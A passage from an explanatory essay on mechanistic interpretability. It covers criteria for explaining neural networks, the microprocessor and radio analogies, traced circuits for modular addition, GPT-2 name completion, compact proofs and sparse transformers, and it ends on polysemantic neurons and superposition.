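An explanation should also let us predict the output for new inputs without running the network. Whenever at least one input is on, the output is 2 minus the number that are on, so it is −5 when seven are on. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, take this standard from the physicist Richard Feynman, who thought we understand a theory if we can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. By that standard, a simulation that predicts an animal's behaviour perfectly isn't enough if we can only get the prediction by running it.

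Finally, an explanation should show what to change to get a different result. For example, someone who knows that h2 cancels the count can make the output positive for one or two inputs but no more by changing the −2 to −1.5. The million-line record doesn't show which change to make, because it describes only the network as it is. This requirement is central to the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation. As Thompson summarises it, to explain something is to show what it depends on, and so to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

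Meeting one of these criteria doesn't guarantee meeting the others. A second copy of a network predicts every output of the original but compresses nothing. *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers found they could control whether a language model expressed a particular fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, by changing as few as four neurons. They knew which neurons to change, but that alone doesn't show how the model gets from the question to the answer.

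### Repairing a radio without a circuit diagram

The doubt that complete data produces understanding is older than modern AI. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik was studying apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, yet models that had seemed complete were failing. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) blamed the way biologists approach problems. As an illustration, he imagined them trying to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components, roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway.

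His biologists buy a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and then remove them one at a time. One researcher finds a wire without which the music stops. It links a long extendable object to everything else, so the object becomes the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory finds that some radios depend on a graphite object instead, and names it the Really Important Component. The argument lasts until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. (An engineer would presumably recognise two aerials for different wavebands.)

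Eventually the biologists have a list of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. With it they can replace a part that has visibly burnt out. But the list is little help if the radio is silent because several adjustable parts are out of tune, since that doesn't show in their appearance or connections. Lazebnik thinks an engineer would succeed because engineers have a better language. A circuit diagram gives the important quantities for each part and lets its reader recognise a familiar unit, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen.

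This is satire rather than an experiment, and part of it doesn't apply to neural networks, because a researcher can read all of the adjustable parts, the weights, exactly. The complaint about language still applies. A printout of *microgpt*'s weights gives every setting in the model, but it doesn't label any group of them as the equivalent of an amplifier.

### Neuroscience applied to a microchip

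Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, turned the joke into a real test. They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, a close variant of which ran Atari's early games console. Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) were connected. Their reconstruction could run the original games in simulation. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, treating the chip as a brain and the games as its behaviour.

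Jonas and Kording chose a chip because textbooks already explain how one works. A processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores, called registers, and a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead towards this description.

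For the lesion study, they forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game could still draw its first frame. This had no effect for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200, and stopped only one for 186. These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors in the chip. Forcing the transistors off instead might well have given different counts, just as the choice between zero and the average changed the result for h2.

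No transistor is specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Each does a small job inside something like an adder, and one game may need that job to start up when another doesn't. A neuroscientist who found 186 brain cells that only *Donkey Kong* needed, out of three games, might still report a group of *Donkey Kong* neurons, but the result would probably not extend to a fourth game. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, because each failure would then have pointed to one function.

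Their other methods found plenty of structure, as the table shows.

| Method | Result on the chip | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong "tuning" to brightness in a few transistors | The tuned transistors they examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
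| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Very weak between pairs, but strong coordination across the group | Brains give similar statistics, although the chip's interactions are far simpler |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences between regions | In *Pitfall*, no sign of the accumulator (where results collect) affecting the registers, which it does |
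| Summarising all the transistors with six patterns of activity | Patterns matching the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Correct, but little help with how the chip processes instructions |

Some of these findings were true, but a reader who didn't already know how the chip worked couldn't have told the useful results from the accidental ones.

Jonas and Kording had the full wiring, an exact simulation and the state of every transistor, so the first two steps of the argument held for the chip. Their analysis still didn't produce the textbook account, which is good evidence against the idea that enough data will explain a system by itself. The chip can be understood, because engineers designed it and teach students how it works. Jonas and Kording agree, and attribute the failure to the methods. They recommend experiments that isolate one computation, analyses that look for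 layers of organisation, and better theories. For example, someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

The study also observed the chip only while games started up, with nobody playing, so the data missed much of what the chip can do. Better experiments could fix that limitation. The advice about theories would be harder to apply to a trained network, because nobody designed the network's internal steps and it may not contain an adder.

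### The same problem in trained networks

Gao and Ganguli imagined that neuroscientists could measure every connection and signal in a circuit, and asked what they would then do with the data. Researchers working on artificial networks already had this access, and even knew every example the network had learned from. Yet Gao and Ganguli thought these researchers still lacked a meaningful understanding of the networks and an agreed test for having one.

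They did list some things researchers could say without simulating a network in detail. Theorists had worked out how the complexity of the functions a network can compute grows with its number of layers. They had also found that the main obstacles in training are saddle points, where the error curves up in some directions and down in others, rather than points where every small change increases the error. These results meet Feynman's standard, but they are about networks in general, so they can't explain why a particular network labelled a particular photograph "cat".

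Gao and Ganguli also proposed studying all the networks that could do a given task instead of just one. Features they all share are probably necessary for the task, while features that vary may be accidents of training that an explanation can leave out. Researchers had done something similar for the network that controls cell division in yeast. They found an enormous number of networks that fitted the data, and only 3% were more robust than the real one.

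All this was written in 2015, when mechanistic interpretability had hardly begun, so it can't settle what is possible now. It does show that researchers could have complete information about a network for years without arriving at an explanation of how it works.

### A short recipe and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording went further in 2019 and gave a reason why a short explanation might not exist. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Go has around 10^1600 reasonably plausible games, and nobody has found a short set of rules for playing it well, despite centuries of instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the rules of good play have a long tail, so however many a book includes, the ones it leaves out would still improve a player's results. If so, a network that plays Go well would have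 to be complicated because good play is complicated.

Everyday knowledge looks even harder to shorten. Their example is balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle. People can recognise about 30,000 categories of object, and they know a good deal about each. A neural network with comparable knowledge has to store it in its weights.

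Lillicrap and Kording argue that human understanding needs a compact description, and that no compact description can reproduce what a system does if it performs well in a complicated world. Such a system must contain a great deal of information about that world, most of which can't be compressed. The code and the training rule can still be compact, because the information comes from the training data. They cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers couldn't readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even those smaller networks weren't readable.

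Lillicrap and Kording then extend the argument to brains, which also learn from the world by changing their connections. A human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, about 750 megabytes, and much of it is redundant or has nothing to do with the brain. The rules of development and learning might therefore be simple enough to describe even if the adult brain isn't. They advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work rather than how it works.

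Some neuroscientists hope for a middle level of description, like temperature, which summarises a gas without tracking its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison holds for complicated abilities. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry effects from early life.

Lillicrap and Kording present the inference about brains as a conjecture and acknowledge that brains may have features, such as strong modularity, that make them easier to understand than artificial networks. Cell types helped researchers model the fly's visual system, which is one reason to take that possibility seriously. Lillicrap and Kording also accept that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet.

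The argument about artificial networks also has a gap, because a system can store a great deal and still use it in a simple way. Nobody can shorten an encyclopedia to a page without losing most of its facts, but a single sentence can explain how to look something up in it. A language model might similarly retrieve thousands of facts by one procedure. Lillicrap and Kording could answer that a network has no separate index, and that its facts and procedures are mixed in the same weights. That may be true, but researchers have to look inside a network to find out how mixed the two are.

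The argument is also about reproducing everything the network does, while an explanation of one output has much less to cover. When a model completes "The capital of Ireland is", what it has stored about balloons probably makes little difference, so the explanation can leave it out.

The training recipe is a poor substitute for an explanation of the trained network. It is short and useful for making large changes, such as getting *microgpt* to produce city names, but it is much less useful for explaining single outputs. If we ask why the model gave "a" a high score after "emm", we can answer only from the recipe that training made continuations like those in the data more likely, and we could say the same of almost any other output. Thompson distinguishes explanations that trace the events leading up to something from those that describe the parts at work in it. The recipe traces events,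 but most questions about a specific output are about the parts.

Thompson also rejects the assumption that a true explanation must be simple. A correct explanation sent by aliens would still be correct if no human could follow it, and people may later learn to follow theories that now seem unintelligible. This is a fair point about truth, but an auditor who has to decide this month whether a model is safe needs an explanation that someone can use.

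### What, how and in which parts

Much of the disagreement comes from using "how it works" for several things at once. The neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate them with a cash register:

- The computational level is what the system computes. A cash register adds.
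- The algorithmic level is the procedure, including how the system represents the information. The register might use decimal numbers, add the last digits first and carry where necessary.
- The implementation level is the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as gears or electronic circuits.

For the original hand-traced network, with two inputs, the computation is "exactly one of the two". Its procedure is to count the inputs that are on and cancel the count if there is more than one. Its implementation is h1, h2 and their weights. A different network can do the same computation by another procedure:

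y = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1)

This network compares the two inputs instead of counting them. It gives the same output as the original for all four input combinations, so nobody could tell from the outputs which procedure a network uses.

The argument from full specification depends on blurring these levels. Anyone with the weights has a complete description of the implementation, at least down to the network's own parts, but doesn't automatically know the procedure. He and colleagues give the example of a language model that produces grammatical sentences. It might first find the subject, then work out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then choose the matching verb. A full record would include any neurons that represent "plural", but it wouldn't label them.

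Marr's levels don't guarantee that a trained network has a procedure simple enough to be worth writing down. The network might rely on thousands of overlapping rules of thumb, as Lillicrap and Kording suspect is the case for Go. A faithful description of the procedure could then be nearly as long as the list of weights.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, is more hopeful. She accepts that a satisfying description may not exist for every network, but thinks it is reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of all the weights and activations. She is very likely right, but a shorter description may still be one that people can't understand. A description a thousand times shorter than the weights of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B would still contain 397 million numbers, and people couldn't understand the ImageNet networks even after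 they were shrunk.

Her method for judging explanations seems more valuable than the prediction. Researchers should use an analysis to form a hypothesis about how a network works, then test it with an experiment. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits in noisy images, and an analysis finds patterns of activity that seem to represent the noise. If the hypothesis is right, removing those patterns should make the network better at reading the digits.

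A wrong explanation can be as satisfying as a right one. Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's remark that the pleasure of understanding is "often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". When a prediction about a brain fails, the researcher can blame an unrecorded region or a chemical that nobody measured, but Lindsay points out that researchers studying an artificial network don't have that excuse.

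### The version of the argument that survives

Following the specification does not explain the output of anything much larger than the hand-traced network, contrary to the original conclusion. A person with enough time could follow every step and still be unable to summarize the steps, predict the next case or say what to change.

None of the evidence here establishes a more cautious version of the claim, that a fully specified network must have an explanation short enough for people to use. The chip has such an explanation because people designed it in units they could understand, but training does not require a network to have such units. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write a short account of everything a large language model does, but a much weaker reason to doubt that anyone will write one for a single output or a narrow behaviour.

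Because a neural network is fully specified, researchers can test any explanation precise enough to make a prediction by changing the part supposedly responsible and running the network again. This doesn't give them a way to find explanations, and computer scientists have proved that some searches for circuits can take an impractical amount of computation. Researchers have to determine whether a usable explanation exists for each network separately, and for a few small networks they have found one that is almost complete.

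## Small networks that have been traced almost completely

The best known of these networks adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. This is called addition modulo 113. Hours on a clock are added modulo 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network and worked out how it does the task.

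The network is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It reads the two numbers and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but kept failing on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call a late jump like this grokking. The jump meant the network had learned a general method of adding that nobody had programmed.

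### Adding with waves

The network's lookup table turns a number a into a position on each of several circles and stores each position as a cosine and a sine. On a circle with frequency k, the position is ka/113 of a full turn from the start, so each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a turn.

Attention and the MLP neurons then combine the positions of a and b into the position of a + b. This takes a rule from school trigonometry, cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y, and a matching rule for the sine. For each candidate answer c, the last set of weights turns the result into

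cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

and adds up these values over the frequencies. A cosine is never greater than 1, and this one reaches 1 only when c is the right answer.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with 7 in place of 113. If a = 3 and b = 5, their sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1. On the first circle, the cosines of 3 and 5 are −0.90 and −0.22, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The rule gives (−0.90 × −0.22) − (0.43 × −0.97), or about 0.62, which is the cosine for 8. There are only three different frequencies modulo 7, and the table shows what each one adds to the score of every candidate.

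| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

The method never divides anything. Eight-sevenths of a turn ends at the same point as one-seventh, so the circle takes care of the remainder.

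The real network uses only five of its 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so the wrong answers don't all get the same score. The right answer still scores highest because it is the only one where all five waves peak together.

Nanda and colleagues first noticed the waves as regular patterns in the weights and activations. They then checked the formula against the network's scores and found that it accounted for 95% of the variation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single frequency explained over 85% of the neuron's activity. When the researchers replaced each of those 433 neurons with its formula, the network's error rose by 3% and its accuracy didn't change.

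The ablations are the best evidence for this explanation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the error much larger, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. If the explanation had missed something important, the second ablation should have increased the error.

The explanation also accounted for the grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for, they could measure them throughout training. The waves began to form after about 1,400 rounds, but accuracy on unseen pairs didn't jump until thousands of rounds later, as training removed the memorised answers.

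### A second procedure, and a dispute about both

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found one that didn't fit this account. Its attention weighted every token equally, so it couldn't use attention to multiply one number's position by the other's. They called Nanda's procedure the Clock and this network's the Pizza.

In the Pizza procedure, the network takes the midpoint between the positions of a and b. For all pairs with the same answer, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the direction of the midpoint gives the answer away. Each frequency then contributes

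|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where p is the number they divide by. The second part is the Clock's score. The first part shrinks it when the midpoint is close to the centre. With 3 and 5 modulo 7, it takes the values 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90, so the right answer scores about 1.75 instead of 3. With 4 and 4, which give the same answer, it would still score 3.

The Pizza formula predicts mistakes when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so they can't distinguish the two sums. Zhong and colleagues tested this by cutting their network down to a single circle. It got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the two numbers, as the formula predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are opposite on one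 circle are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the single-circle scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

Training can therefore produce networks that give the same answers by apparently different procedures, like the two small networks for "exactly one of the two". But later work has revised both accounts. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, looking at all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, the neurons' totals, before negative ones were set to zero, formed the same flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They concluded that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm and that the pure Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

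In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), many of the same researchers had already proposed a single scheme to cover both. In their scheme, each frequency picks out a group of candidate answers, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups share. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks' groups don't have sharp boundaries, so the networks need a few extra frequencies to identify the answer reliably, but the number of frequencies they need grows only with the logarithm of p.

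*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which trained networks on addition modulo 31, makes me doubt that this is settled. Zhong and colleagues had measured how little a network's score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers being added, a and b. Their Clock network got 0.85 and their Pizza network got 0.17. The 2026 networks all got above 0.97, so by that measure they are Clocks. Whether a network counts as a Clock or a Pizza may depend on whether one looks at its outputs or its neurons. The paper also shows that a good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Clock's waves explained 81% of the variation in artificial scores made from the Pizza formula.

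Researchers dispute the middle step, where the network combines the two numbers. The circles have held up well, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found them. But researchers were still arguing about the middle step years later, even though the network has only one layer and passed every check its first investigators tried.

Multiplication modulo a prime was harder to explain. Networks learned it, but when researchers looked for waves, they found every frequency present at once, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to the analysis. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is the remainder of a power of 3. For example, 5 is the remainder of 3⁵. To multiply 3 by 5, one can add the exponents 1 and 5 to get 3⁶, whose remainder is 1, the same as that of 15. Arranging the numbers by exponent instead of by size left only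 a few frequencies and showed that the network was adding exponents. Whether people could understand the weights depended on the order in which they listed the numbers, which illustrates Lazebnik's point about having the right language.

### Completing a sentence in GPT-2

Unlike a network trained only to add, GPT-2 small learned from ordinary text. It is the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model and has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", and GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of their examples.

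A person could do this by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that do roughly the same. They worked backwards from the output, looking at each step for the heads that the part they were studying relied on. To test a head, they replaced its activation with the one it produced on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach only that part.

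| Heads | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | 9 | At the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Bring this information to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
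| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. Nobody is sure what the negative heads are for. Wang and colleagues suggest that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The backup heads surprised the researchers. When they removed all three name movers at once, the gap between the scores of the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Ablation can therefore make a part seem unnecessary even when that part normally produces most of the result.

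The 26 heads in the circuit kept 87% of the gap between the two names when every other head was fixed at its average. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came at least as close to the full model, so this test could not show that a circuit was complete. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The results agreed when the researchers chose the heads at random or by class. When they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 87% of the original gap, which meant the circuit left out something the model was using.

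Wang and colleagues also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They didn't try to explain what the MLP blocks do, although the model couldn't do the task without the ones after the first layer. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some of the heads that most affected the output didn't attend to either name.

The researchers used the circuit to predict a weakness. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence named John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

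This was the most detailed account of a language model's behaviour when it came out, and researchers still use the task as a test case. Later work gives some reason to think the 26 heads are not the only way GPT-2 can do the task. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its attention used fewer connections, then compared the most important heads before and after. The two sets overlapped only partly, though more than expected by chance. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks at the sentences GPT-2 gets wrong. It found the model was right only 79.7% of the time, probably because the paper counted any next word other than the correct name as a mistake, whereas Wang and colleagues compared only the two names.

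### Using an explanation to prove something

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used an explanation of a small network to prove that the network is right at least a certain share of the time, without running it on every input.

Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned to give larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and then copy what they attend to. A number that is three higher than another therefore gets about forty times the attention, and the largest usually dominates.

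The simplest proof is to run the network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but the number of runs needed multiplies by 64 with each number added to the list.

The second proof uses the structure of the network. An attention head takes an average, so the network does at least as well on a mixed list as on the worst of the simpler lists made from its parts. For the list 5, 9, 2, 3, the simpler lists keep the largest number, 9, and the last number, 3, and use at most one other value, as in 5, 9, 5, 3 or 2, 9, 2, 3. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get 5, 9, 2, 3 right. The proof only has to check the simple lists, and it counts a mixed list as wrong whenever the network gets one of its simpler lists wrong.

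The shortest proofs also rely on the method the network learned. Because attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number, a proof can cover all sufficiently small numbers as one group, using the worst case for its members.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple lists | About 34 million | 95.31% |
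| Also group the small numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee gets weaker. The last row leaves out a refinement, which is a better way of adding two quantities when one barely varies. The researchers could use this refinement because they knew how the network worked, and it doubled the guarantee without requiring more computation. Guarantees were also tighter for the networks whose attention came closest to depending on size alone, so a proof can be used to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this because an explanation must be both accurate and simple to score well.

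The main obstacle is whatever the explanation leaves out. Small unexplained remainders tend to cancel in experiments, so researchers can ignore them there, but a proof must cover the case where they combine in the most harmful way. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the tables of weights behind the attention scores, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Their network had only one layer, and the remainders could build up further with each added layer.

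### Training a network to be readable

The networks described so far came from ordinary training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every step. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand was not zero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

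The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it with every other part fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One of the tasks is to close a piece of quoted text. In Python, text that opens with a double quotation mark has to end with one, and the same goes for single marks. If the code so far is `print("hello`, the circuit works as follows:

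1. In the first MLP block, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron as its key. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron as its value, and so copies the type of mark to the last token. A positive value raises the score of the double mark, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

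This whole circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, counting each place where a part reads from or writes to the residual stream. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections in total, so the circuit doesn't fully explain what they do in other code. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the parts keep the same meaning across all the training data.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to mean a list inside a list. Averaging is a poor way to count because the result shrinks as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, but among a hundred tokens they give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would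 fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. I find this more convincing than the size of the circuits, because the explanation correctly predicted an error that nobody had noticed, both in the model it came from and in others.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the model worse at predicting code. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described keeping circuits readable beyond that size as a challenge. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion weights, more than ten thousand times as many.

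Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones, so they also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained a sparse model to match an existing ordinary model, along with a translation between the two models' activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close with the other mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

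Others have since built on the sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones have a meaning that people can state, far more than in an ordinary model. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models trained at five levels of sparsity and is more cautious about claims based on circuits. Gao and colleagues themselves say that fixing parts at their averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is the real one.

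### What large models lack

In all these cases, researchers could state the task exactly before they looked inside the network. For modular addition and finding the largest of four numbers, a rule gives the right answer and a computer can try every input. For predicting names and quotation marks, researchers could generate as many examples as they liked, each with one correct next token. No such rule defines a good reply to a request for legal advice, so it is much less clear what an explanation of that reply would have to explain.

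The researchers also recognised the procedures they found. Mathematicians have long used waves to study remainders, and it is easy to see how crossing out the repeated name solves the problem. The method for multiplication modulo a prime looked unreadable until someone tried the right transformation, even though the mathematics was already in textbooks. A large model may use procedures that no textbook describes, which would be harder to recognise.

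How completely a network can be traced also depends on its size and on what else it has to do. The adding network and the largest-of-four network use all their weights for one task. GPT-2 small uses the same heads for many tasks, and its explanation is the least complete of the four, even though the task studied is easy and the model is tiny by current standards. Researchers also did most of this work by hand. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted, which they had picked because they looked simple.

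## Which parts of a network carry meaning

A trace is readable only if its steps mean something. Wang and colleagues could describe how GPT-2 picks a name because the function of most of the 26 attention heads can be stated in a sentence. They didn't explain the MLP blocks, which hold most of the weights in a typical language model. To trace those, researchers first have to decide what counts as a step. They can treat each neuron as a step, look for patterns spread over many neurons, or divide up the weights. Much of the field started with neurons and later largely abandoned them. In late 2026, researchers were debating whether that had been a mistake.

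### Neurons

Neurons are the obvious parts to examine first because the network is already divided into them. Researchers find out what a neuron responds to by running many inputs through the network and looking at the ones that activate that neuron most. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues did this for InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Many of its neurons responded to one recognizable thing, such as curves at a certain angle or the heads of dogs. But neuron 55 in layer 4e responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

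Neuron 55, which responds to both cats and cars, became the best-known polysemantic neuron. Suppose the network labels a photograph of a cat sitting on a car "tabby cat", and neuron 55 was highly active just beforehand. Its activation doesn't show whether it was responding to the cat or the car.

Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated it and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. Using only that description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect description would get 1.

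Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7, the level at which a description accounts for about half of the variation. That test mixed random passages with ones that activated the neuron strongly. On random passages alone, 732 neurons scored above 0.7.

A simple neuron can get a low score because GPT-4 described it poorly or made poor predictions from a good description. The network's design also affects how easy its neurons are to interpret. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an experiment in which Anthropic changed the function that neurons apply to their totals. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, though the change may also have made some of the remaining features harder to find.

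### Five features in two neurons

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. People often use the two terms interchangeably. Anthropic researchers developed the idea of superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They proposed that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activations, and letting the directions overlap.

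For example, the activations of two neurons can be plotted on a plane, with one neuron on each axis and negative values allowed. Two features fit perfectly, one on each axis. To fit five, the network can space them evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart.

To read a feature, the network multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's pair and adds the results. For directions of length 1, this gives the cosine of the angle between the stored direction and the direction being read. A stored feature therefore interferes with the readings of other features, adding cos 72° = 0.31 to each neighbour's and cos 144° = −0.81 to those of features two places away.

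| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B | Reading when only 1 is on | Reading when 1 and 2 are on | Reading when 1 and 3 are on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

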